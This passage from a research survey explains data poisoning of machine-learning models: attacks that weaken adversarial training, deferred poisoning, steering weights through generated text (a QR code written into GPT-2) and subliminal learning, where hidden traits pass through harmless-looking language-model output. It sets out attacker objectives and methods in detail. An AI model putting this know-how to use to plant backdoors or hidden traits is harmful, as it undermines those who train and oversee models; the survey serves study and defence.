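| Altered by 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | −0.1 | The strong feature only |

In the second row, the supplier's shift and the training budget cancel exactly, so adversarial training on the altered data produces the same fragile classifier as ordinary training on clean data. Although the owner carried out the defence correctly, the model is almost perfect on ordinary inputs and almost always wrong under attack.

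A larger training budget solves the problem. In this setting the owner needs $\varepsilon+\eta=0.3$, and Tao and colleagues proved that with anything less the classifier still relies on all the weak features. They also proved that a budget of $2\varepsilon$ is enough for any data. If the supplier has moved a picture by at most $\varepsilon$, every point within $\varepsilon$ of the original lies within $2\varepsilon$ of the altered version. The worst-case loss at $2\varepsilon$ on the altered data is therefore at least as high as the worst-case loss at $\varepsilon$ on the originals, so if training makes the first loss low, the second is low too. This helps only if training can reach a low loss with the larger budget and the owner knows, or can guess, how large the supplier's changes were.

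Shifting the features against the correct label instead does no harm under adversarial training in this setting. The weak features then point to the wrong label in the training data, and the classifier ignores them.

### The effect on photographs

To carry out the attack on photographs, Tao and colleagues changed each training picture so as to lower a practice network's loss on the correct label:

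$$\min_{\|p_i\|\le\varepsilon} L\big(F(x_i+p_i,\theta),\,y_i\big)$$

The practice network that worked best was slightly robust, trained adversarially with a budget of 2 steps of pixel brightness. The researchers altered every training picture by up to 8 steps, then trained new networks adversarially on the altered pictures with a budget of 8. Preparing CIFAR-10 took about 36 minutes. The table gives accuracy after training on clean and on altered pictures. The attack was AutoAttack, a standard suite of test-time attacks.

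| Dataset | Ordinary accuracy: clean | Ordinary accuracy: altered | Under attack: clean | Under attack: altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 82.2% | 88.1% | 47.0% | 35.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 56.2% | 62.2% | 24.3% | 18.7% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 94.0% | 96.1% | 50.5% | 35.4% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 49.3% | 55.9% | 18.5% | 12.5% |

Ordinary accuracy rose in every case, so an owner who checked only that would think the altered data had improved the model. The rise fits the theory, because non-robust features help on unaltered pictures. To check this explanation, Tao and colleagues repeated the relabelling experiment of Ilyas and colleagues, using the poisoned model to make the faint changes. A network trained on the resulting pictures scored 56.8% on ordinary test pictures, compared with 27.5% when the changes came from a model trained adversarially on clean data. The poisoned model had evidently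 learned far more from non-robust features.

The same altered pictures also worked on five other architectures, whose accuracy under a simpler attack fell by 12 to 14 percentage points.

Raising the training budget on CIFAR-10 from 8 to 14 brought accuracy under attack back to 48.6%, slightly above the clean model's 47.0%. Ordinary accuracy fell from 88.1% to 80.0%, about two points below the 82.2% that a model trained on clean pictures with the usual budget would have reached. The rest of the drop was accuracy that the model had gained from fragile patterns. Across three versions of adversarial training, the best budgets were 12 or 14, somewhat below the theoretical 16. An owner would have to search for the right budget by repeating a slow training process.

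The attack's main limitation is that it requires altering most of the dataset. Accuracy under the simpler attack was 50.6% when the training set was clean and 43.7% when 80% of the pictures were altered. When 20% were altered, it was still 50.6%, so the changes had no measurable effect. The supplier who can change only 1,000 of the bank's 100,000 records would achieve nothing this way. Tao and colleagues have a different adversary in mind, an organisation that releases a whole dataset for others to examine but doesn't want competitors to build robust models from it.

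### Poison prepared for robust training

Some attacks on adversarial training need fewer altered pictures because they aim to cause a single mistake. *Assessing Vulnerabilities of Adversarial Learning Algorithm through Poisoning Attacks* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2023) starts from gradient matching, which Geiping and colleagues used to make a network misclassify one chosen picture. Against ResNet-18 networks trained adversarially on CIFAR-10, the original method never worked when the target picture was unaltered, and it worked in only 2.5% of runs when the target also had a slight adversarial change.

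Zhang and colleagues changed the method by computing the gradients on an adversarially trained practice network and favouring alterations that already gave that network a high loss. If a picture is already close to its worst case, adversarial training will change it little, so the poison will survive. With either kind of target, the new version succeeded in 62.5% of runs on CIFAR-10 and 97.5% on Tiny ImageNet. The accuracy curves on ordinary test pictures were almost the same as for clean data.

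The conditions favoured the attacker, though. The attacker could change pixels by 16 steps, while the owner trained against changes of 2. Zhang and colleagues note that the attack can change the answer on an unaltered target only if the attacker is allowed larger changes than the owner trains against. They altered 4% of CIFAR-10, all from one class, which is 40% of that class. On Tiny ImageNet they altered 0.5%, as many pictures as one of its 200 equal-sized classes contains. When the owner trained a different architecture, VGG-11, the attack never worked on unaltered targets.

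Longer training made the poison more effective. In one test with 1% of CIFAR-10 altered, the poisoning succeeded 0% of the time after 40 passes through the data, 62.5% after 60 and 100% after 80. By then, the network had begun to overfit, and its accuracy on new pictures under attack was falling.

The choice of target may matter too. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) hypothesizes that a picture is hard to poison if networks trained on clean data classify it correctly throughout training and from many starting weights. If so, success rates averaged over random targets hide large differences between pictures.

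Other researchers have attacked training methods that come with a guarantee. In randomised smoothing, the owner adds random noise to an input many times and takes the class that the network chooses most often. If that class has probability $p_A$ and the runner-up has $p_B$, no change to the input smaller than

$$r=\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

can alter the result. Here $\sigma$ is the strength of the noise, $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and $r$ is called the certified radius. With $\sigma=0.25$, a vote of 90% to 10% gives a radius of 0.32, and a vote of 60% to 40% gives only 0.06.

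Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues (2020), in *How Robust are Randomized Smoothing based Defenses to Data Poisoning?*, tried to shrink this radius for one class of pictures. On CIFAR-10 they altered only the pictures of ships, by about 8 steps of brightness, and left the labels correct. The average certified radius for ships fell from 0.521 to 0.059 in networks trained on noisy pictures, which is the usual preparation for smoothing. It fell less with two stronger training methods, from 0.593 to 0.379 and from 0.504 to 0.271.

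Their analysis of a one-dimensional classifier suggests why this works. If the permitted change is small compared with the gap between the classes, the best attack moves the target class's training points away from the other class. The learned boundary follows them and ends up closer to the real points. As in the stability attack, the harmful change makes the training data look easier. In the same model, moving a tenth of the class's points by 10 units has the same effect as moving all of them by 1.

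An owner who computes the certificates can see this damage, because the guarantees are still true but cover much smaller changes. An owner who checked each class separately would also see that the share of ships the smoothed network classified correctly fell from 86% to 27% with the usual method. Neither check would reveal the cosine backdoor of Goldwasser and colleagues.

### Deferred poisoning

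He, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Deferred Poisoning*, aimed at owners who train in the ordinary way. They wanted a model that performs normally in validation and becomes unreliable only later, when it meets noise or a deliberate attack. The attacker trains a practice network and adjusts the alterations $\delta$ to solve

$$\min_{\theta,\,\delta}\ L\big(F(x,\theta),y\big)+L\big(F(x+\delta,\theta),y\big)-Q(x+\delta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon$$

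The first two terms keep the loss low on the original picture and on the altered one. The last term, which the attacker makes as large as possible, measures how sharply the loss curves around the altered picture:

$$Q=\operatorname{tr}(H^{\top}H)$$

The Hessian $H$ is the table of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the pixel values. It measures how quickly the slope of the loss changes as the pixels change. $Q$ is the sum of the squares of its entries. If a picture has $n$ pixel values, the curvature in the most sharply curved direction is at least $\sqrt{Q/n}$, so a large $Q$ guarantees at least one sharply curved direction.

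Near a low point of the loss with curvature $c$, moving a distance $h$ raises the loss by about $\tfrac12 c h^2$. With $h=0.1$, the loss rises by 0.01 if $c=2$ and by 1 if $c=200$. The loss at the low point can be the same in both cases, so ordinary validation wouldn't show the difference.

The attacker alternates between training the practice network on both versions of the pictures and adjusting the alterations with the weights fixed. Computing the full Hessian took about 8 seconds per picture, so He and colleagues replaced it with a product of the Hessian and a single vector, which took 0.008 seconds.

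The owner receives only the altered pictures and trains without the $Q$ term. The derivation explains why curvature makes a model fragile, but it doesn't prove that a new model trained on these pictures will inherit the curvature. The evidence that it does comes from experiments in which He and colleagues altered whole training sets by at most 3 steps of brightness. They prepared the alterations with one network, VGG16, and tested them on several. The last two columns give the smallest change that fools the model under DeepFool, a standard attack, as an average percentage of the picture's overall size.

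| Dataset and network | Accuracy: clean | Accuracy: altered | Smallest fooling change: clean | Smallest fooling change: altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyImageNet, ResNet-18 | 72% | 72% | 0.28% | 0.09% |
| TinyImageNet, DenseNet-121 | 74% | 73% | 0.24% | 0.08% |
| SVHN, VGG16 | 95% | 88% | 5.39% | 1.10% |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 94% | 89% | 2.57% | 1.24% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 89% | 75% | 1.19% | 0.32% |
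| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 81% | 76% | 1.24% | 0.39% |

The hidden perturbations made the model more fragile every time, but they left validation accuracy intact only on TinyImageNet. On CIFAR-10 it fell from 89% to 75%, which would worry any owner who knew roughly what to expect. The effect on TinyImageNet was also smaller when measured with PGD, the attack that owners most often use in adversarial training. By that measure, the smallest change that fooled ResNet-18 fell only from 0.50% to 0.42%.

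Altering fewer pictures hides the attack better but weakens it. With 40% of CIFAR-10 altered, VGG16 kept 87% accuracy, and the DeepFool figure was 0.73%. With 20% altered, the model was slightly harder to fool than the clean one on two of the three measures.

He and colleagues also measured accuracy under a PGD attack. On CIFAR-10, the clean VGG16 scored 71% and the poisoned one 21%. On SVHN, they scored 88% and 53%. The attack must have been mild, because Tao and colleagues found that ordinarily trained networks on CIFAR-10 scored 0% under a standard attack, whether or not anyone had altered the data. Deferred poisoning therefore matters mainly when the attacker makes very small changes to an image, since an ordinary model already has little robustness against a stronger attack.

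Ordinary models usually cope with some random noise, but the poisoned models coped less well. He and colleagues tested this only on CIFAR-10. Gaussian noise, the most common kind, lowered the clean VGG16's accuracy from 89% to 80% and the poisoned one's from 75% to 45%. For ResNet-18, the clean model fell from 81% to 60% and the poisoned one from 76% to 41%. The poisoned models started with lower accuracy, which explains part of the final gap, but they also lost more, 30 points against 9 for VGG16 and 35 against 21 for ResNet-18. Such a model could fail in fog or poor light even if nobody attacks it.

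Adversarial training didn't undo the damage. By another measure, based on a one-step attack, it raised the smallest change that fooled the poisoned VGG16 only from 0.58% to 0.71%, compared with 1.86% for a clean model without adversarial training. Training that directly flattens the loss around each input raised the poisoned model's figure to 1.72%.

The stability attack had already lowered robustness without lowering ordinary accuracy when He and colleagues presented deferred poisoning as a new threat. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) treats attacks on robustness as a separate category. It lists two other methods that make a model less resistant to adversarial examples while preserving its normal performance, one by Zheng and colleagues and the Adversarial Robustness Poisoning Scheme.

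### A weakness without a secret

A backdoor's secret trigger gives the adversary a way to attack that others lack, but anyone with access to the model can exploit general fragility using published attack software. The owner can run the same software to see how easily the model fails. With general fragility, the adversary's advantage is knowing in advance that the weakness is there.

That advantage may still matter. An owner who finds that a model is fragile can't conclude that somebody made it so, since honest training on clean data often produces a fragile model too. In the stability attack, the evidence of tampering is that accuracy under attack is 35% instead of the 47% that clean data would have given. Researchers know what accuracy to expect on CIFAR-10, but a bank training on its own loan records has no such figure to compare with.

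To find this weakness, an owner also needs test data from a source other than the supplier. Suppose the supplier in the statistical example shifted the bank's test records by 0.2 as well. Each weak feature then averages 0.3 in the test set, and a simulated attack of 0.2 still leaves it at 0.1. The fragile classifier would pass the robustness test almost perfectly, then fail under the same attack on real applications.

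The supplier may also have a small advantage over other attackers. Someone who can't read the model's weights can train a substitute and find adversarial examples for it, which may also fool the real model. The supplier has the exact data that the owner trained on, so its substitute is likely to share more of the real model's fragile patterns, though a competitor with similar data could do nearly as well.

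Sharp curvature is also a poor guide to backdoors. Granziol (2026), in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, studied poisoned examples with changed labels in kernel regression, a mathematical model of very wide neural networks. Let $r$ be the distance between a triggered input and a tight cluster of poisoned examples, and $\ell$ the distance over which the model treats inputs as similar. If the poison shifts the model's output by $\Delta f$, the main part of the curvature it causes at the triggered input is

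$$\frac{r^2}{\ell^4}\,(\Delta f)^2$$

With $\ell=1$, $r=0.1$ and a shift of 1, this is only 0.01, and it approaches zero as the triggered input gets closer to the poisoned examples. An effective backdoor can therefore leave the loss almost flat, even at the inputs that trigger it, whereas deferred poisoning works by making the loss steep around ordinary inputs.

In experiments on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, Granziol found that backdoors became effective before they became visible in the curvature. Once the attacker had poisoned enough images, the direction of greatest curvature began to look like the trigger. Penalising the model during training for reacting strongly to small input changes made the backdoors less effective, but it always lowered ordinary accuracy.

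## Experiments on how precisely data can steer the weights

The backdoors that come closest to being weaknesses only an adversary can find require the adversary to set some of the weights, or to draw the random numbers that become weights. A data supplier might get the same result indirectly, by choosing records that lead honest training to the weights the supplier wants. Recent experiments have steered individual weights through data alone, but only when the attacker knew almost everything about the training run.

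### How a record affects the finished model

Gradient matching works out the alterations on a practice network and relies on the victim's training steps to add up in the same direction. A more direct approach is to calculate how a change in the data affects the model at the end of training. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, made this practical for large models. They write $z$ for whatever the attacker can change, such as the pixels of some training pictures, $\mathcal A(z)$ for the model that training then produces, and $\phi$ for a score of that model. The metagradient is

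$$\nabla_z\,\phi\big(\mathcal A(z)\big)$$

It gives the rate at which the finished model's score would change if the attacker slightly changed each entry of $z$ and retrained the model.

Take a made-up model with a single weight $\theta$ that trains on two numbers, $x_1$ and then $x_2$. Each step moves the weight a tenth of the way towards the number:

$$\theta_1=0.9\,\theta_0+0.1\,x_1,\qquad \theta_2=0.9\,\theta_1+0.1\,x_2=0.81\,\theta_0+0.09\,x_1+0.1\,x_2$$

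If the score is the final weight, the metagradient is $(0.09,\ 0.1)$. Raising $x_1$ by 1 raises the final weight by 0.09. $x_1$ has slightly less effect than $x_2$ because the second step partly overwrites the effect of the first. In a real network, the effect of a record also depends on the starting weights and on all the other records.

An attacker can compute the metagradient by working backwards through the training run, but this requires the state of the model at every step. Recording every operation would take terabytes even for a small network that reads handwritten digits. Engstrom and colleagues' algorithm, REPLAY, saves a few states and reruns short stretches of training to recreate the rest. For 1,000 steps, it can do this by running the training about four times and storing roughly 30 states at once. Each rerun must match the original run exactly, so the attacker has to fix the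 order of the data and all other randomness in their own copy of the training. *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (2017) describes an earlier method that runs a shortened training process in reverse.

With ordinary networks, the metagradients were often infinite or useless, because tiny changes in the data had erratic effects. Engstrom and colleagues adjusted the network to respond more smoothly, for instance by reordering some layers and scaling down the output. They then altered 1,000 of 40,000 training pictures from CIFAR-10 to do as much damage as possible, and accuracy fell from 92% to 78%. The best earlier attack lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point under the same rules. The researchers trained a new network from random weights in every round, so the alterations weren't tied to one seed. The alterations also worked on a standard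 network without the adjustments, where accuracy fell from 92.8% to 82.6%.

The attacker could change the pixels by any amount and change the labels too, so these alterations were not hidden perturbations. Most owners would also notice such a large loss of accuracy.

### Rewarding text for its effect on the weights

Text is harder to adjust than a picture, because a word can't change by 1%. Thrush, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target*, got around this by training a language model, the generator, to write the training data. Their method, Dataset Policy Gradient, repeats four steps:

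1. The generator rephrases a batch of Wikipedia articles.
2. A fresh copy of a second model, the target model, trains on the rephrasings.
3. Each rephrasing gets a reward based on its effect on the trained model.
4. Reinforcement learning makes the generator more likely to write the kind of text that earned high rewards.

To calculate the rewards, Thrush and colleagues multiply the loss on each text $x_i$ by a number $w_i$. Every $w_i$ equals 1, so the training is ordinary, but the computer can still work out what a slight change in $w_i$ would do:

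$$r_i=\frac{\partial}{\partial w_i}\,\Phi\big(\mathcal A(w)\big)\Big|_{w=1}$$

$\Phi$ measures how close the trained model is to the attacker's goal. The reward $r_i$ is positive if giving text $i$ slightly more influence would have brought the model closer. Without these per-text rewards, the generator would get only one score for the whole dataset from each complete training run, and learning from such scores could take thousands of times more compute.

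The goal can be any quantity that changes smoothly with the weights, including the weights themselves. In the most striking demonstration, Thrush and colleagues tried to draw a QR code in a corner of the output weights of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. They took a patch of 21 by 21 weights and made a matching grid $Y$ of $+1$s and $-1$s. If $P_0$ is the patch before training and $P$ the patch afterwards, the loss to minimise is the average over the patch of

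$$\ln\!\big(1+e^{-20\,Y\,(P-P_0)}\big)$$

This is small when the weights have risen where the grid has $+1$ and fallen where it has $-1$. To see the picture, one subtracts the original weights and colours each square by whether its weight rose or fell.

In each of 200 rounds, the generator wrote 98,304 rephrasings, and GPT-2 trained on them for 96 steps of 1,024 texts each. After the last round, 96 steps of ordinary training on the generator's text produced a QR code that a scanner could read. Thrush and colleagues ran this experiment only once and didn't test the generator separately on new articles. They tested a smaller picture more thoroughly, the number 67 in a patch of 6 by 7 weights. The first run came close. A second run, with a different sample of articles, got all 42 squares right using text based on articles the generator had not trained on. The generator's rephrasings still looked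 like encyclopaedia entries, such as a short biography of a German rally co-driver.

The picture consists of very small changes to the weights. At the learning rate used, each step could move a weight by at most about 0.000005, so 96 steps could move it by at most about 0.0005. GPT-2's output weights are typically around 0.1 in size.

### Why the optimiser mattered

Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves each weight in proportion to its gradient. Adam, an optimiser that is standard for language models, keeps a running average $m$ of each weight's recent gradients and another, $v$, of their squares. It then moves the weight by

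$$-\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt v+\epsilon}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant. A weight whose gradient stays near 0.001 moves about as far as one whose gradient stays near 1. Under SGD it would move a thousandth as far. This may help to explain how a faint but consistent bias in the text can decide which way a weight moves.

In the tests with the number 67, only the generator that learned from 96 simulated steps of Adam produced a perfect picture. Simulating 8 steps or 1 step gave worse results. SGD failed to produce the picture, although Thrush and colleagues tried up to 14 learning rates. Both the attacker's simulation and the final training used SGD in those tests, so they don't show what happens when an attacker simulates the wrong optimiser.

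Another experiment gives some evidence that generated text can still work when the simulated training differs from the real training. The goal was to make a small Llama model better at predicting text in German, Spanish, French or Italian, and the generator's instructions didn't mention translation. The generator learned to write in the right language with simulated Adam but not with simulated SGD. The SGD version's text still helped a model that trained with Adam, lowering its perplexity on Spanish, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from 204 to 54, compared with 31 for the Adam version's text. The Adam version's text also lowered the perplexity of a closely related Llama model, which the generator had not trained against, from 163 to 20.

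Thrush and colleagues proved that, under certain smoothness conditions, their rewards push the generator in nearly the right direction. The proof assumes SGD, and they only conjecture that something similar holds for Adam.

The generated text also didn't always look innocent. When the goal was to shrink GPT-2's output weights overall, the generator wrote gibberish, which a quality filter would probably catch. When the goal was to make a model predict a particular 32-character code, the generator wrote the code into its texts.

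### What the attacker needed to know

In the QR experiment, the attacker had GPT-2's exact starting weights, knew the optimiser, the learning rate and the number of steps, and wrote every text that the model trained on. A company that fine-tunes a public model does reveal its starting weights, and shared starting weights also matter in subliminal learning, where harmless-looking text passes one model's traits to another. But a bank that draws its own random weights doesn't reveal them, and a supplier of 1% of its records would have to outweigh the other 99%. Thrush and colleagues didn't test whether the QR code would still appear if the attacker didn't know the starting weights or wrote only a small share of the data.

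*Infusion* (Rosser, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) alters a smaller share of the data. It makes slight edits to existing training examples using influence functions, which estimate an example's effect without working back through the whole training run. On CIFAR-10, editing 0.2% of the training data was competitive with openly inserting poisoned examples. According to *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026), *Infusion* changed behaviour reliably only in image models, and its effects on language models faded with longer training.

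An attacker can also learn which data work by trial and error, without reading any weights. In *Pick Your Poison*, a 2026 paper unrelated to the 2023 one of the same name, Muhamed, Diab and colleagues planted backdoors in a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. With the trigger and the number of poisoned examples fixed, success ranged from 3% to 80% depending on which examples they chose. Their method trains a predictor on a few hundred trial runs, uses it to rank millions of possible sets of examples, and tests the most promising few. It raised success by an average of 30 percentage points over the best methods that score each example separately. Those methods ignore how examples interact, since two strong ones may teach the model the same thing and two weak ones may complement each other. The attack controls what the model does when the trigger appears, which is a much looser goal than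 setting particular weights.

### How much data a chosen model takes

*Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence* (Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2020) shows how an attacker can pick a complete set of weights for a convex model, such as logistic regression, and then find training data that will produce those weights. With suitable settings, such a model has a single best set of weights, so training ends there whatever the seed.

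Their attacker repeatedly trains a model on the data so far, finds the record where that model's loss most exceeds the target model's, and adds that record to the training set. With enough added records, the trained model gets as close as desired to any target that training could produce. So a supplier could in principle steer a bank's simple credit model to almost exactly the weights the supplier wants. But the attacker in this proof knows all the clean data and the training procedure, can add records with any values and labels, and may need to add very many.

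Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, worked out a minimum. Training can come to rest at the target weights $w$ only if the gradients of the clean and poisoned records cancel out there:

$$g_{\text{clean}}(w)+\varepsilon_d\,g_{\text{poison}}(w)=0$$

The two gradients are averages, and $\varepsilon_d$ is the number of poisoned records per clean record. The clean records usually pull the weights away from the target, and the poisoned ones have to pull equally hard in the other direction. In logistic regression, there is a limit to how hard a single record can pull against the clean data along the direction of $w$. That limit is about 0.278, which gives

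$$\varepsilon_d\ \ge\ \frac{\langle w,\,g_{\text{clean}}(w)\rangle}{0.278}$$

If the clean pull is 0.139, the attacker needs one poisoned record for every two clean ones. A supplier who adds 1,000 records to the bank's 100,000 can reach only targets with a clean pull below about 0.0028. There are also models that no training data can produce.

To test this, Lu and colleagues damaged models by editing their weights directly and then tried to reproduce the damage by adding poisoned pictures to the training set. The table gives the accuracy loss in percentage points. The last column gives the calculated minimum amount of poisoned data needed to reproduce the edited weights, as a share of the clean data.

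| Dataset and model | Direct editing | 3% poison | 100% poison | Minimum share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 70.9 | 23.0 | 67.0 | 115% |
| MNIST, convolutional network | 24.8 | 9.6 | 23.8 | 98% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 21.7 | 13.7 | 18.3 | 129% |
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-34 | 24.8 | 13.2 | 20.2 | 108% |

An attacker who could only add data needed about as many poisoned pictures as there were clean ones to match an attacker who could edit the weights. Even the 3% results overstate the attack's strength, because the poisoned pictures could contain impossible pixel values. When Engstrom and colleagues later tested the same attack and allowed only valid pictures, it lowered accuracy by less than one point.

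These minimums are less reassuring for the bank than they look. Lu and colleagues chose targets that perform badly, so the clean data pushed the weights strongly away from them. A model with a latent weakness performs well on clean data, so that data may hardly push the weights away from it, in which case the minimum share is close to zero.

For deep networks, meeting the condition also shows only that training could stay at the target, not that it would get there. Goldwasser and colleagues' network of three identical copies, whose gradients are all zero, meets the condition with no poisoned data, but nobody would expect ordinary training from random weights to reach it. A deep network's final weights depend on its starting weights, and the supplier doesn't know the bank's starting weights.

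### When poisoned data can imitate malicious gradients

Researchers have proved that poisoned data are as powerful as more direct interference in one setting, federated learning, where many participants train together and each sends in gradients computed from their own data. A malicious participant can send any gradient they like. *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) showed that they can achieve the same result by poisoning their data and sending the gradients honestly computed from it. The theorem covers personalised systems, in which each participant has their own version of the model, and it assumes that the system reliably learns what each participant wants if they provide enough data.

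The survey *Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning* (2024) explains how the proof constructs the data. The attacker works backwards from the malicious gradients to a model that would produce them, generates random inputs, and labels each one as that model would. The attack worked in tests on linear regression and classification.

The theorem doesn't cover the bank, which trains one model on pooled records rather than a separate model for each supplier. The construction would also be a poor way to keep a secret, because anyone who obtained the poisoned records could train on them and learn the attacker's chosen model, much as Kaneko's defender learns a trigger rule from its labels.

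### From a picture to a cryptographic backdoor

Using data to write a QR code into a model doesn't show that data could also write a signature check, which is a much harder target. Each of the QR code's 441 weights counts separately, so every weight that moves the right way improves the score, and a scanner can tolerate some wrong squares. A signature check needs many weights in several layers to work together, and a half-finished check may be useless. The attacker could avoid that problem by using the finished checker's weights as the goal, but those might be far from the model's starting weights, and the QR experiment moved each weight by only a tiny fraction of its usual size.

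The compressing-layer backdoor of Bogdanov and colleagues looks like a more realistic goal. It needs $Az\approx 0$, where $A$ is the layer's matrix and $z$ is a secret list of numbers, and data could gradually reduce the length of $Az$ because it varies smoothly with the weights. In a layer with 784 columns, changing each entry by about 4% of its typical size would be enough, if the changes were exactly right. But the layer is never trained in the original construction, so a supplier could influence it only if the bank trained it, and the existing proof of undetectability wouldn't cover the result. The necessary change to each row is a multiple of $z$, so a bank that had kept its starting weights could subtract them from the trained ones and might be able to recover the secret, just as subtraction reveals the QR code.

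In a convincing experiment, the supplier would control a small share of the training set, work within a strict perturbation budget, and not know the bank's seed. After the bank trained its model, the supplier would have to exploit the weakness with little effort, using a secret key. Independent teams with the weights, the starting weights and all the records would have to search for the weakness and fail. Their failure would still be weaker evidence than a proof that finding it requires solving a hard mathematical problem. A useful first step would be to repeat the QR test with unknown starting weights and mostly ordinary text.

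None of these 2026 experiments attempted this. Thrush and colleagues mention subtle poisoning only as a possible risk of their method, and Kaneko remarked in October 2026, six months after the QR result, that no such attack is known.

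## Language-model experiments with hidden signals in harmless-looking text

Thrush and colleagues needed 200 rounds of optimisation to draw a QR code in GPT-2's weights. But a language model may also pick up another model's trait by training on text that the other model wrote about something unrelated, even if nobody optimised that text. Alex Cloud and colleagues described this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning.

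In their best-known experiment, Cloud and colleagues gave a chat model, the teacher, a system prompt (a standing instruction that comes before the user's question) telling it to love owls. They had the teacher continue lists of random numbers and removed any reply that referred to owls. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on the remaining lists. Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) report in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* that the student named owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. Computer code and worked solutions to maths problems also transmitted traits. So did numbers from a teacher fine-tuned to behave harmfully, even after Cloud and colleagues removed numbers with bad associations.

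The effect mostly did not transfer between different models. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) notes that it almost vanished when a Qwen student model was trained on data from GPT-4o.

### The theorem for a shared starting point

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about a teacher and a student model that start from the same weights. As Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) state it in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, one small enough training step on the teacher's output, whatever its subject, moves the student's weights towards the teacher's.

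A simplified version of the argument starts with weights $\theta_0$ that both models share. The teacher acquires its trait by taking one small step, $\Delta_T$, that lowers a loss measuring the trait. The student then learns to match the teacher's output on some input $x$. Let $J$ be the table of derivatives that gives the change in the output on $x$ when each weight changes slightly. The teacher's output differs from the student's by about $J\Delta_T$. With a squared-error loss and learning rate $\eta$, the student's step is

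$$\Delta_S\approx\eta\,J^{\top}J\,\Delta_T,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta_T\cdot\Delta_S\approx\eta\,\|J\Delta_T\|^2\ \ge\ 0$$

A squared length can't be negative, so the student never moves against the teacher's step, and it moves at least partly in the same direction unless the two models give the same output on $x$. The teacher's step lowered the trait loss, so the student's step lowers it too, even if $x$ has nothing to do with the trait.

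A made-up model with two weights multiplies each weight by one entry of the input and adds the results. The teacher and student both start with weights $(1,1)$, and the teacher's weights then move to $(1.2,\,1.1)$. On the input $(1,-1)$, the teacher outputs 0.1 and the student 0. With a learning rate of 0.1, the student's weights move by $(0.01,\,-0.01)$. The second weight moves the wrong way, but the step as a whole still goes partly in the teacher's direction, since the dot product of the two steps is positive ($0.2\times0.01-0.1\times0.01=0.001$). On the input $(1,-2)$, both models output $-1$, so the student's weights don't change.

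If the student instead starts at $(2,2)$, it outputs 4 on the input $(1,1)$, while the teacher outputs 2.3. The difference in starting points outweighs the trait's effect, so both of the student's weights fall by 0.17, whereas the teacher's training had raised both.

Gradient matching depends on the same kind of alignment, but the attacker has to search for data that has it. A teacher that shares the student's starting weights produces such data just by generating text. A bank that fine-tunes a public model meets the theorem's first condition, because the data supplier can download the same model and use it as the teacher.

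The theorem's other condition is that the steps are small. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that the theorem guarantees only the student's first step, and that later steps may go in a different direction if the teacher has moved far from the shared start. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, found that the exact guarantee also fails when both models take many steps, though some of the alignment remains.

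Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested this on a small network that reads handwritten digits, with ten outputs for the digits and three spare ones. The teacher learned the digits, and the student learned only to match the teacher's three spare outputs on pictures of random noise. Over 100 runs, the student recognised 55% of real digits on average, against 10% for guessing. Its training steps agreed with the digit-learning direction 78% of the time, but very weakly, with an average cosine of 0.0075. When Kitkana and Arora removed the part of each step that agreed with that direction, accuracy fell to 10%, but the student matched the spare outputs just as well.

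The theorem fits the owl experiment less closely. That teacher got its preference from a prompt, so its weights were unchanged, and the student was trained only on the numbers the teacher generated, not on the probabilities it assigned to them. Another explanation is needed for why a prompt affects the numbers in a way that lets training pass on the preference.

### Explanations for the effect in language models

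Researchers first looked for the signal in tokens, which are the words, numbers and fragments that a language model reads and writes. Zur and colleagues suggested in 2025 that certain numbers are linked to certain animals inside the model, so that making a number more likely also makes "owl" more likely. Schrodi and colleagues then found that the effect persists even when the model is trained on tokens without such links. They traced it to a few places in the text where teachers with different preferences would choose different next tokens.

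Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, object that neither account explains how training on these tokens changes the student. They looked at activations, the lists of numbers that a model computes as it processes text. If $h(s,x)$ stands for the activations on a question $x$ after a system prompt $s$, the average effect of the trait prompt is

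$$v_{\text{teacher}}=\mathbb E_x\big[h(s_{\text{trait}},x)-h(s_{\text{neutral}},x)\big]$$

This is a steering vector, which shifts a model's behaviour when someone adds it to the model's activations. Removing it from the teacher while the teacher wrote the numbers eliminated nearly all of the effect on students. Students trained on the usual data had learned a similar vector, and reversing that change removed more than half of the trait.

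This explanation also accounts for why preferences for some animals don't transfer, which is that their vectors have little effect on the model's preferences. For four of the sixteen animals tested on Qwen, including rabbits and frogs, adding the vector never made the model name the animal, and those preferences didn't transfer. The explanation also accounts for why transfer between model families fails, since each model represents a trait in its own way. A trait vector from OLMo, another family, made OLMo worse at predicting Qwen's numbers.

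The choice of optimiser mattered too, as it did for the pictures in GPT-2's weights. Plain stochastic gradient descent failed to pass on the trait because a few very large gradients outweighed the weak but consistent signal, while Adam let that signal build up.

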